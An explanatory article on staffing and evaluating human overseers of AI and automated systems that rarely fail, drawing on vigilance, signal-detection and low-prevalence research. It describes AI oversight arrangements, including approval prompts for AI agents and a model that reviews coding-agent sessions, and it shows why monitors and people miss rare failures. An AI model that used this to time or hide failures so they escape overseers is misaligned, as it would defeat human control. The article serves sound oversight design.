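# Staffing and evaluating human oversight roles for AI systems that rarely fail

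## What is the job of overseeing a system that rarely fails?

Human oversight of an automated system means watching it do a task, judging whether it is doing the task acceptably, and stepping in when it is not. An overseer is the person an employer assigns to do this, such as an operator in a nuclear control room, a safety driver in a self-driving test car, or a radiologist who checks what diagnostic software has found in a scan.

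Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. According to *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, the law requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Oversight becomes difficult when a machine rarely fails. Someone who oversees a machine that breaks once a year spends the year watching it work, without the constant practice they would get if it broke every ten minutes. The employer is paying them to respond during the few minutes when it fails, and those minutes may come during somebody else's shift.

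### A definition, a loop and three aims

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition from the same seminar. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's behaviour and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

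Requiring oversight to be "deliberate" excludes much of what is called oversight, because a named person must hold the role, with training and a place in the organisation. When the group tried its framework on a hiring system that scores video interviews, it wrote down who was responsible for what and saw from this that two designated overseers might each leave the checking to the other.

Oversight is a loop with four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide, and intervene. For example, a radiologist might use software that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The radiologist notices that a mark looks wrong, judges whether the error endangers the patient, decides to override the software, and changes the report. This alters the situation, and monitoring starts again. Doing nothing is also a decision. When the system rarely fails, it is nearly always the right one, which is partly why the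 job is hard to do well.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims of oversight, ranked from least to most demanding. Handover means a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means spotting bad output and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means rejecting bad output and accepting good output well enough that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

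Synergy is very hard to achieve when the machine is already reliable. If a system makes one error in 10,000 actions, an overseer who catches it but wrongly overrides two good actions doubles the number of errors from one to two. The ranking also suits radiology better than driving, because a handover at 45 miles per hour, with a second or two to spare, can be more demanding than an unhurried check of a scan.

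### The watcher, the approver and the responder

The job takes three forms, which differ in what reaches the overseer and when.

A continuous watcher attends to the system the whole time it runs. Control rooms have the most explicit version of this role. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out the duty in its *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976). The operator must be alert, must keep an unobstructed view of the panels, and may not leave the marked area, except in an emergency, until a qualified and properly briefed colleague has taken over. Nobody should take the controls of two reactors at once. The NRC has since revised the guide, and announced a third revision in its *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2008).

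Safety drivers are continuous watchers too, usually with far less structure around them. On March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her correctly or predicted her path. Uber's design did not let the automated system brake in an emergency and relied on the safety driver to avoid a collision or make it less severe. The driver was looking down towards a phone, looked up about one second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named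 the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for weak supervision of its drivers and for having no adequate means of dealing with automation complacency, the habit of checking a reliable machine less than its risk warrants.

An approver, by contrast, accepts or rejects one output or action at a time, and the machine waits for the decision. Lawyers and engineers often call this having a human "in the loop", while someone who monitors the system and can intervene is "on the loop". The radiologist is an approver. So is a programmer who answers approval prompts, the requests for permission that an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) sends before its next action. No action goes ahead while the approver is looking elsewhere, but the approver can still accept one without checking it properly. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets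 that reward quick acceptance over scrutiny.

A responder does other things, or nothing, until an alarm or a request comes in. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, staffs its remote assistance this way. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the remote staff answer questions that the driving software sends, and do not continuously monitor any vehicle. The software can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, compared with the 3,000 people it would take to put a watcher in each car.

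The drawback of that saving is that nobody is alerted to a failure that doesn't trigger a request for help. Uber's software, which tracked a pedestrian for five seconds without recognising her, might never have triggered one. Partly for this reason, a 2026 investigation by US Senator Ed Markey's office concluded that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when the car has no human backup behind the wheel.

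Oversight can also be designed so that responders come in only after the AI has acted. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described a system in which an AI model reviews the sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents after they end, then passes suspicious cases to people. Those people learned of an action too late to stop it, but they could prevent the next one.

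Real jobs combine these forms of oversight. A reactor operator watches the panels and responds to alarms, and an air traffic controller who works with conflict-prediction software monitors traffic while accepting or rejecting the software's suggestions. The distinction still matters for staffing, because a remedy for inattention does little for a person who approves suggestions too readily.

### Bainbridge's argument

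The classic account of why this work is hard is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which comes down to monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Automation also removes the practice people need to do these tasks well.

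Taking over requires manual skill and a working knowledge of the process, both of which fade with disuse. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but an operator who must act at once doesn't have that time. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than an ordinary day even though they have had less practice than an ordinary operator.

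Monitoring a system that rarely fails is harder than it looks. Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore detect problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken. The traditional way to hold operators' attention is to make them keep a written log, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

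Bainbridge thought another problem was more serious. The employer installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its reasoning in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the judgement the computer was installed to replace.

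Bainbridge's five-page paper draws on other people's data, and not every part of its argument applies everywhere. In Tempe, the driver's attention failed rather than their judgement, since anyone watching the road can recognise a person pushing a bicycle. Radiology is closer to the reverse, since the workflow has a radiologist look at every scan, and the open question is whether they can tell when the software is wrong. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, see the same irony in AI-based medical diagnostics, where the people whose imperfections the AI was meant to overcome end up overseeing it. They also point to cases in which operators did catch a machine's errors, so Bainbridge's description of the monitor's task as "impossible" is too strong as a general rule.

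Bainbridge argues that a process should stop itself automatically where stopping it is cheap and simple. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. A well-drilled human makes sense as the safeguard only for slower failures. The most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may therefore need the largest investment in training. Overseeing them is also one of the worst kinds of job, "very boring but very responsible".

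### Hits, false alarms and rare failures

Evaluating or comparing overseers requires a few terms from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people distinguish a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

The hit rate is the share of failures that the overseer catches, and the miss rate is the share that the overseer misses. The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the overseer wrongly treats as failures. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are failures.

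Two further terms explain where the hit rate comes from. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell failures from normal cases at all. The response criterion is how much evidence the overseer wants before calling something a failure. An overseer can raise the hit rate without getting any better at the job, simply by crying failure more often, and the false alarm rate then rises too. Sensitivity, written d′, separates skill from readiness to object:

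d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means the overseer is guessing.

The same measures describe automatic alarms, where the effect of rarity is easy to calculate. If an AI system performs 10,000 actions a day and one is a failure, a monitor with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1% (a d′ of about 3.2) will flag about 100 of the 9,999 normal actions each day. It will also flag an average of 0.8 real failures a day. The responder therefore gets about 100.8 alarms a day, of which roughly one in 126 is real.

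Nothing is wrong with the monitor. Keep it exactly as it is and change only the prevalence:

| Failures per 10,000 actions | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8% |

Changing the criterion does not solve this problem. If the engineers set this monitor to catch 95% of failures, with the same sensitivity, its false alarm rate rises to about 6.4%. The responder then gets about 640 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 670 is real. For half the alarms to be real at the original hit rate, the monitor would have to falsely flag no more than one normal action in 12,500. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same calculation for cars and found that, because collisions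 are rare, only a small proportion of even a good system's warnings will precede one.

How people respond to such alarms depends on whether they can check them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, put 56 students in charge of a simulated chemical plant, where they did arithmetic to keep supplies flowing and also answered a quality alarm. The alarm had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Only the prevalence of faults differed between groups, so the share of alarms that were real ranged from one in ten to nine in ten. When students couldn't verify alarms, the group whose alarms were real one time in ten ended up answering about 16% of them.

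Ignoring alarms was sensible in the experiment, which paid as much for a correct dismissal as for a correct response. But outside the laboratory, if one alarm in 126 is real, responding is worthwhile whenever a missed failure does more than 125 times as much harm as a needless response, which may well be the case for a reactor or a car. In a second experiment, participants could check each alarm against other data and were far less inclined to ignore alarms, though the workload from other tasks still affected how they responded. So a responder needs the means to investigate and enough free time to use them, and 100 false alarms a day take up some of that time.

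Rare failures are also hard to study. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022) recorded brain activity in 18 people while they supervised a simulated aircraft that chose the wrong way round an obstacle in 40% of trials. The experimenters needed that many errors for their statistics, and each participant saw 120. If the aircraft had failed once in 10,000 trials, each participant would have needed 1.2 million trials to see as many.

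### What an employer has to settle

Waymo screens its remote staff on driving history, criminal record, drug use, colour blindness and spatial recognition. These checks are reasonable, but none directly measures whether a person will notice something that almost never happens.

The employer must also decide how to prepare people for a failure they may never encounter, since ordinary work will not maintain the skills they would need, and how to keep them alert through the hours of a shift when nothing goes wrong. Even attentive people miss rare failures, and good intentions do not prevent this.

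Finally, an employer needs to know whether the overseer would act. Gaube and colleagues point out that, besides noticing a failure, an overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that is still possible at that moment. Employers usually judge workers by past results, but an overseer of a system that rarely fails has few. At one real failure a year, an employer would need decades of records to tell an overseer who catches 80% of failures from one who catches 60%.

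## Why do attentive people miss rare failures?

An overseer can miss a failure because they have been watching for too long, because failures are rare, or because the machine has worked so well that checking it seems pointless. Most oversight jobs combine all three causes, and after an accident investigators can seldom tell which one led to the miss, but experiments can separate them. If overseers miss failures because failures are rare, giving them extra rest breaks may not reduce the number they miss.

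### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had an obvious reason to try hard. They still noticed fewer blips as a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 chapter from the US National Research Council. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

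Mackworth built a blank dial with one pointer, which moved a step every second. About a dozen times in 20 minutes, or roughly once in a hundred movements, the pointer skipped a step, and the person watching had to report it. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break. Detection dropped by about 10% after the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours.

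The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection, or the slowing of response, as time on watch increases. In later experiments, most of the loss came earlier than Mackworth reported. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15, and on very demanding displays it can begin within the first few minutes. The half hour that Bainbridge took from Mackworth's work is therefore closer to when the decline levels off than to when it starts.

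Mackworth also tried to stop the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*), but a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour rest, or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. Any theory of the decline has to explain why these interventions helped when urging did not.

### What runs down during a watch?

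Resource depletion is the oldest theory still in wide use. According to this theory, watching for something rare is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it. Some evidence fits this theory. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* (2023) describes a test in which people responded to most items and had to hold back on a few. When the task was demanding, their accuracy at holding back fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks. When it was easy, accuracy stayed at about 65% throughout. If boredom were the whole problem, accuracy should have fallen more in the easy version.

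The rival to the depletion account is that watching is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021) had people watch dots move towards an object in the middle of a screen and press a button if a dot failed to turn away in time. When half of the relevant dots failed to turn, people improved with practice and settled at a miss rate of about 17%. When only 6% failed, the miss rate climbed from 40% in the first block to 76% in the last, after about half an hour on the task. Each block of the rare condition held only two targets, so the 76% is a rough figure, but misses clearly rose in that condition and fell in the other. This is hard to explain by depletion, because the screen was equally busy in both conditions and people did better in the one that demanded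 more responses.

A third group of theories holds that people weigh the effort of concentrating against what they get for it and gradually try less hard, without any mental resource running out. *An Electromyographic Analysis of the Effects of Cognitive Fatigue* (2021) reports muscle recordings from people doing a long reaction task. Over time, they moved sooner, started more wrong movements, and made more fast guesses. The researchers took this as a loss of willingness rather than ability, since people who could no longer do the task would not need to hurry. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects* (2019) describes the same trade-off in tasks that last over an hour, where people keep up their speed by sacrificing accuracy.

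Speeding up makes most sense as an explanation for why approvers miss failures, since they must answer every case and can save effort by answering quickly. People who monitor a display continuously tend to slow down. In a 1978 study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people watched a simulated radar display of the kind the researchers expected in a highly automated control centre. Ten signals appeared in each half hour, and over two hours people took longer and longer to spot them.

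Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single account explains the decrement, and that control over attention, motivation, mind wandering, the pull of other activities and the person's surroundings all play a part. They also cite new experiments in which the minds of more motivated or more interested people wandered less and their performance declined less, which is hard to explain if attention is simply a resource that runs out. This seems to conflict with the failure of Mackworth's pep talks, but telling people to concentrate probably doesn't make the task more interesting.

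The theories make different predictions about sensitivity and criterion, and researchers have argued over them since 1963. That year, one pair of psychologists reported that watchers only become more reluctant to report a signal (a change in criterion), while another pair reported that they become worse at telling signals from non-signals (a loss of sensitivity). A 1995 review that pooled 138 experimental conditions supported a real loss of sensitivity. In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of the apparent loss in modern experiments comes from the way sensitivity is calculated.

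When false alarms are rare, growing caution can look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose an observer with a true sensitivity (d′) of 4 judges 100 normal cases early in a watch and 100 more late in it. In between, the observer becomes more cautious but no less sensitive, and the hit rate falls from 90% to 70%. The true false alarm rate also falls, from 0.33% to 0.03%, but with only 100 normal cases in each period, the observer will probably make no false alarms in either. Because d′ can't be calculated from a false alarm rate of zero, researchers commonly substitute half a false alarm, or 0.5%, in both periods. They then calculate that d′ fell from 3.9 to 3.1.

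Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replied that the 2016 experiment was unsuited to measuring sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate also think that Thomson's group ignored much of the older evidence. The best recent test still supports Thomson's group. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, gave 356 people a fast, noisy task designed to wear down their sensitivity. They varied the strength of the signal to separate poor discrimination from lapses, when people respond without regard to what is on the screen. Over time people became more cautious and lapsed more often, but their sensitivity did not fall.

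Most of the vigilance decrement is probably due to lapses of attention and growing caution, so an overseer in the second hour can probably still recognise a failure if they are paying attention when it happens and are willing to believe it. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) provides some evidence against this. It reports a large drop in d′, a measure of how well people tell signals from noise, over an 18-minute task, and a smaller drop among people who received feedback. But d′ is calculated only from hits and false alarms, so lapses lower it too, since people can't discriminate between things they aren't looking at.

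### Rarity on its own

People miss rare things even when they can look at each case for as long as they like. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Their volunteers looked for target objects in cluttered images that imitated baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, although the targets were no harder to see. Psychologists call this rise in the miss rate the low-prevalence effect.

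A change in the response criterion is enough to make attentive overseers miss rare failures. In a simple model, each case gives the overseer an amount of evidence, x, that something is wrong. Normal cases average 0 and failures average d′, both with a standard deviation of 1. The overseer objects whenever x is above the response criterion, c.

An overseer who wants to make as few errors as possible should object exactly when a failure is more likely than not. Before looking, the odds of a failure are p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. Evidence of strength x multiplies those odds by e raised to the power (d′x − d′²/2). Setting the result equal to 1 and solving for x gives the best cut-off:

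c = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

At 50% prevalence the logarithm is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. As failures become rarer it moves up, and more of the real failures fall below it. For an observer with a d′ of 3, which is good by the standards of most detection tasks, the results are:

| Prevalence | Best cut-off | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 93% | 6.7% |
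| 10% | 2.2 | 78% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 49% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 3.8 | 21% | 0.007% |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 6% | 0.0002% |

At 1% prevalence, 10,000 cases include 100 failures. The observer in the table misses 51 of them and raises 12 false alarms, for 63 errors in all. With the cut-off that is best at 50% prevalence, the same observer would miss only 7 failures but raise 661 false alarms. So a skilled and fully attentive person can miss half of all failures because they are trying to be right as often as possible.

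The problem is counting misses and false alarms equally. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best cut-off at 1% prevalence returns to 1.5 and the hit rate to 93%, but someone has to deal with those 661 false alarms. At one failure in 10,000, a miss would have to be about 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify the same cut-off. But an overseer deals with annoying false alarms every day and may never experience a miss.

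People seem to shift their cut-off only part of the way towards the one that minimises errors. The volunteers in the 2005 experiment missed 30% of targets at 1% prevalence. If their d′ was near 3, which would fit their 7% miss rate at 50% prevalence, they would have missed 51% with the error-minimising cut-off.

Attentive people also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model with two thresholds, one for how much evidence searchers need before calling an object a target and one for how long they search before giving up. The paper's meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications addresses the first threshold. When targets were rare, that threshold became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not reliably change.

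When experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, the criterion shifted by roughly one standard deviation more than it did without feedback. If targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that "nothing there" was correct, so people learn to keep giving that answer. Summaries at the end of a block had no reliable effect, though all the evidence on those came from a single publication. The size of the overall shift may be overestimated, because the smaller studies found larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

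Working overseers are probably prone to the low-prevalence effect even though they seldom learn whether they were right. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found little or no effect without feedback, but they had not told participants how common the abnormal cells were. They point to earlier studies in which medical experts knew that disease was rare and showed the effect without feedback. People who oversee a reliable machine also know that failures are rare. This is also a reason to plant artificial failures in their work, because doing so changes what they expect to find.

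### Is it really mind wandering?

Searching for rare targets is boring, so daydreaming may cause the misses attributed to the criterion. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analysed data from 60 people who searched online for a letter T among Ls, 1,420 times each. The T appeared on 10% of trials for 27 of them and on half the trials for the other 33. After a quarter of the trials, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else.

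People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the increase was larger in the rare-target group. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, adding how common targets were did little to improve their predictions. Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering accounts for most of the low-prevalence effect, though they do not claim that it accounts for all of it.

The result is striking, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. The experimenters assigned prevalence at random but could not assign mind wandering, so something else, such as fatigue, may have caused both the wandering and the misses. They also withheld feedback, reasonably, because people might otherwise have reported mind wandering only after learning of a mistake. But Caruso's results suggest that the criterion shifts least without feedback, which leaves more for mind wandering to explain. For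 trials with a target, the best-fitting model also left out prevalence, even as a cause of mind wandering. If rarity did not make minds wander, mind wandering could not explain why people miss rare targets. Other parts of the analysis did find more wandering in the rare-target group, so the claim remains plausible, but results from one simple task at 10% prevalence are not yet enough to overturn twenty years of work on the criterion.

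Another objection is that many misses are response errors. Someone who has pressed "no" forty times in a row may press it again despite seeing the target. Fleck and Mitroff argued this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), where people who could take back their last answer caught most of the rare targets. Wolfe's group later found that people searching harder, baggage-like images still often missed rare targets even when they could correct their answers. Response errors therefore matter most when the failure is easy to see and the response is habitual.

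### When the machine has earned trust

In the experiments so far, people searched for targets themselves. An overseer instead watches a machine that is already supposed to handle the problem, which adds automation complacency. The NTSB faulted Uber for failing to address this complacency.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the classic demonstration, by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993). In a flight simulator, people with no pilot training had to keep the aircraft on target, manage fuel and watch the engine gauges for faults. When they did all three jobs by hand, they caught over 70% of the engine faults. They caught substantially fewer when automation watched the gauges and they had to catch only the faults it missed, while still doing the other two jobs. The drop disappeared when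 watching the automation was their only job.

The experimenters also compared people whose automation stayed equally reliable throughout the session with people whose automation switched between high and low reliability. The first group caught far fewer of the automation's failures. People have grounds to look elsewhere when a machine performs consistently, but not when its performance varies.

The effect disappeared when participants had only one job, which shows how complacency differs from the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's watchers had nothing else to do, and their performance still declined. Parasuraman's participants moved their attention to jobs that needed it more. In later eye-tracking studies, people likewise looked at the raw instruments less often when automation was monitoring them. Some of this is sensible, because if a gauge is nearly always fine and the fuel is not, a good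 operator looks at the fuel. To show that someone was complacent, an investigator would need to know how often they should have looked, and few accident reports include that figure.

Looking less also leads to what researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who supervise a task they no longer perform lose track of its current state. This problem adds to the fading skills that Bainbridge described, and it can develop within minutes. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet were busy with an indicator light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. It crashed in clear weather. The crew had the skill to fly the aircraft but were wrong about what it was doing, so they had no reason to use that skill.

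*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested whether people's minds wander more when they supervise a machine they trust. Sixteen volunteers each supervised an autopilot that steered around obstacles, in two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot chose wrongly in 40% of cases on one day and 7% on the other. The volunteers trusted the worse autopilot less and found it more demanding, but their minds wandered about as often with either one, contrary to the paper's hypothesis. Mind wandering did increase with time. Thoughts unrelated to the task made up 30% of reports in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten.

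With 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and an autopilot that fails 7% of the time is far less reliable than the systems this kind of work usually involves. Still, the experiment suggests that distrusting a system doesn't stop people from daydreaming. Having something to do may matter more. Gouraud and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots had more unrelated thoughts at higher levels of automation when they didn't need to interact with the system.

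### Do professionals do any better?

Most of this evidence comes from volunteers who had no stake in the outcome, but trained people also show the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professional searchers. Lyu and colleagues tested medical professionals on blood cells, which they work with professionally, and found an effect in the same direction as in novices, but smaller. Earlier researchers added positive cases to a clinic's normal workload and found the effect in readers doing their real jobs.

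Professional work differs from the laboratory in ways that affect the criterion. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) note in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* that airport screeners can reject a bag merely because they are unsure, and a colleague then searches it by hand. A false alarm takes a few minutes, which should make screeners readier to object than a student who loses a point for one in an experiment. But screeners often have only about six seconds per image, with a queue waiting. Eye-tracking studies of such searches also show that searchers sometimes never look at the threat, and sometimes look straight at it but fail to recognise it among overlapping objects. These misses have little to do with rarity itself. Greater alertness or a looser criterion would do little to help a screener who doesn't know what a dismantled weapon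 looks like.

The evidence for a vigilance decrement is weaker outside the laboratory. Peter Hancock, in *In search of vigilance* (2013), argued that psychologists had largely created the problem by making people stare at displays that nobody would choose to watch. Studies of more complicated displays give contradictory results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one experiment in which people watched three displays at once and their performance declined from the first signal. It also describes a series of experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline. Performance also held steady among people who had practised a detection task over several hundred trials, until it became automatic. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* reports that lapses became more frequent during a monitoring task that required thought,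 but that the changes partly cancelled out and had only modest effects on people's answers.

The sceptics have a good case against using Mackworth's curve to predict when attention will decline in every control room. Finding out how long a screener or an operator can usefully watch requires field studies of that job. The evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare is stronger, but it is also limited, especially at the very low rates that matter most here. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of cases, and few studies of any kind have gone below 1%. The bottom rows of the table above are calculations, not measurements of real overseers.

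Steady performance doesn't necessarily mean good performance. In the experiments with many sources, people's performance hardly declined over hours of watching, but they missed a good share of the signals from the start.

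## Who is chosen for the work?

Some people catch far more signals than others on a long watch, and some keep up their performance for longer. An employer who could identify these people in advance would prevent some misses. Psychologists have looked for a way to do this for decades, with little success. In 1982 Roy Davies and Raja Parasuraman reviewed the research and called its practical implications disappointing. Matthews, Warm and Smith (2017), in *Task Engagement and Attentional Resources*, quote that verdict and say that a 2008 review reached a similar one, although general cognitive ability now looks more useful than it did in 1982.

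### Personality, ability and boredom

In some experiments, introverts have done better at vigilance tasks than extraverts, and optimists better than pessimists. Weldon and Shingledecker (2009), in *Vigilant Warrior™*, list several such results and describe a larger test funded by the US Army. They gave 210 psychology students personality questionnaires and short intelligence tests, followed by a 12-minute watch in which pairs of letters flashed up in quick succession. Half of the students had to report any matching pair, which meant comparing only the two letters on the screen. The other half had to report only the pair OO, which meant comparing each pair with one held in memory.

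A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that two things are unrelated. These are some of the correlations with the number of targets the students detected:

| Measure | Comparing on screen | Comparing with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsivity | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Absent-mindedness and similar traits | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Vocabulary | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Reasoning with letter sets | 0.27 | 0.26 |
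| Engagement before the watch | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Engagement after the watch | 0.46 | 0.40 |

With 105 students in each group, chance could easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.19 in either direction, so the two personality measures in the table do not help an employer. Shaw, Matthews and colleagues (2010) seem to have analysed the same 210 students in *Individual differences in vigilance*. They did find that extraverts detected fewer targets, but concluded that personality was a weak predictor and that ability and engagement were better ones.

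Engagement here means how energetic, motivated and focused people say they feel. It is hard to select for, partly because someone who has just done well may feel engaged for that reason. Engagement also varies from day to day, so an employer who tests applicants once learns only how they felt that day. Matthews and colleagues tested 204 people on two separate days, and 96 of them had a cold on the second. The colds reduced both engagement and detection, and the drop in engagement statistically accounted for the whole effect on detection.

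There may also be no general skill at watching. Vocabulary helped only the students who had to remember the target. When Matthews and colleagues gave another group of students both kinds of task, a model that treated skill at each kind as a separate ability fitted the data better. *Predicting Performance, Subjective States And Coping Strategy In A Vigilance Task* likewise reports that the traits that matter depend on whether the task is sensory or cognitive and, for emotional traits, on how many displays a person watches. A test that identifies people who are good at watching radar might not identify people who are good at reading an AI agent's commands.

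Measuring boredom proneness isn't much use for choosing people to work eight-hour shifts, though it sounds like the trait that should matter most in a job where almost nothing happens. In *Watching the Clock*, Kass, Vodanovich and colleagues (2001) gave people a boredom questionnaire and a version of Mackworth's clock test. The more boredom-prone people did worse for the first ten minutes but no worse after that, perhaps because by then everyone was bored.

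Kerce (1985), in *Boredom at Work*, reviewed the research for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, which wanted to know how to staff nuclear weapons security. Kerce thought that features of the job, such as repetition and unused skills, predicted boredom better than a personality scale did. Guards must make fast decisions in an emergency, and the people best at that are probably the most bored the rest of the time. In one Army study, intelligence correlated 0.33 with boredom on a dull task. But this boredom may harm performance less than one would expect. Among long-distance truck drivers, the men with higher intellectual ability were somewhat more bored on a monotonous road, but their performance didn't suffer.

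Kerce suggested selecting people who tolerate boredom, but presented this as a hypothesis that still needed testing. An employer who selects for this trait may end up with people who don't pay attention to the task. According to Kerce's review, active daydreamers are among the people who cope best with dull work, and Dewis and colleagues found that people miss more rare targets when their minds wander.

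### A short watch as a work sample

It is better to have applicants do some watching. Weldon and Shingledecker recruited another 462 people, gave them the 12-minute watch and a shortened set of other tests, and then had them monitor a simulated battlefield map for an hour. A tank with two gun barrels led a column of vehicles across the screen. The barrels appeared for a twentieth of a second, once a second. Of the 462 people, 110 looked for a difference in length between the barrels. The rest looked for times when both barrels were longer than a standard they had to remember, and some of them also had cues or a second task.

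Among the 110, ability tests explained 9% of the differences in sensitivity (d′), the 12-minute watch explained another 20%, and engagement added 4%. Among the others, the figures were 15%, 12% and 1%. Personality was again unrelated to performance. Weldon and Shingledecker call the 12-minute watch the strongest predictor, which is clearly right for the first group. In the second group ability explained more, but the researchers entered it into the analysis first, so its figure includes whatever both measures explain.

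Correlations are hard to judge by eye, but a standard calculation turns them into something an employer can use. Suppose the employer hires the fifth of applicants with the highest test scores. On the test, these people average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean of all applicants. Their expected advantage on the job, also in standard deviations, is:

advantage = 1.4 × (correlation between test and performance)

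All the predictors together correlated 0.57 with performance in the first group. This gives the average hire an advantage of 0.8 standard deviations, so they would do better than about 79% of applicants. With a correlation of 0.1, about that of the personality measures, the average hire would do better than 56%, compared with 50% if hiring were random.

The 79% is probably optimistic. Weldon and Shingledecker developed the test and fitted their formula to the same people they evaluated it on. The participants also seem to have gone straight from the short watch to the long one, so a bad night's sleep would have lowered both scores. The bigger problem is that targets were frequent, with students in the earlier study detecting more than 15 every two minutes. A test like that can show whether someone keeps concentrating on a demanding display, but not whether they would react properly to the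 first failure in a year.
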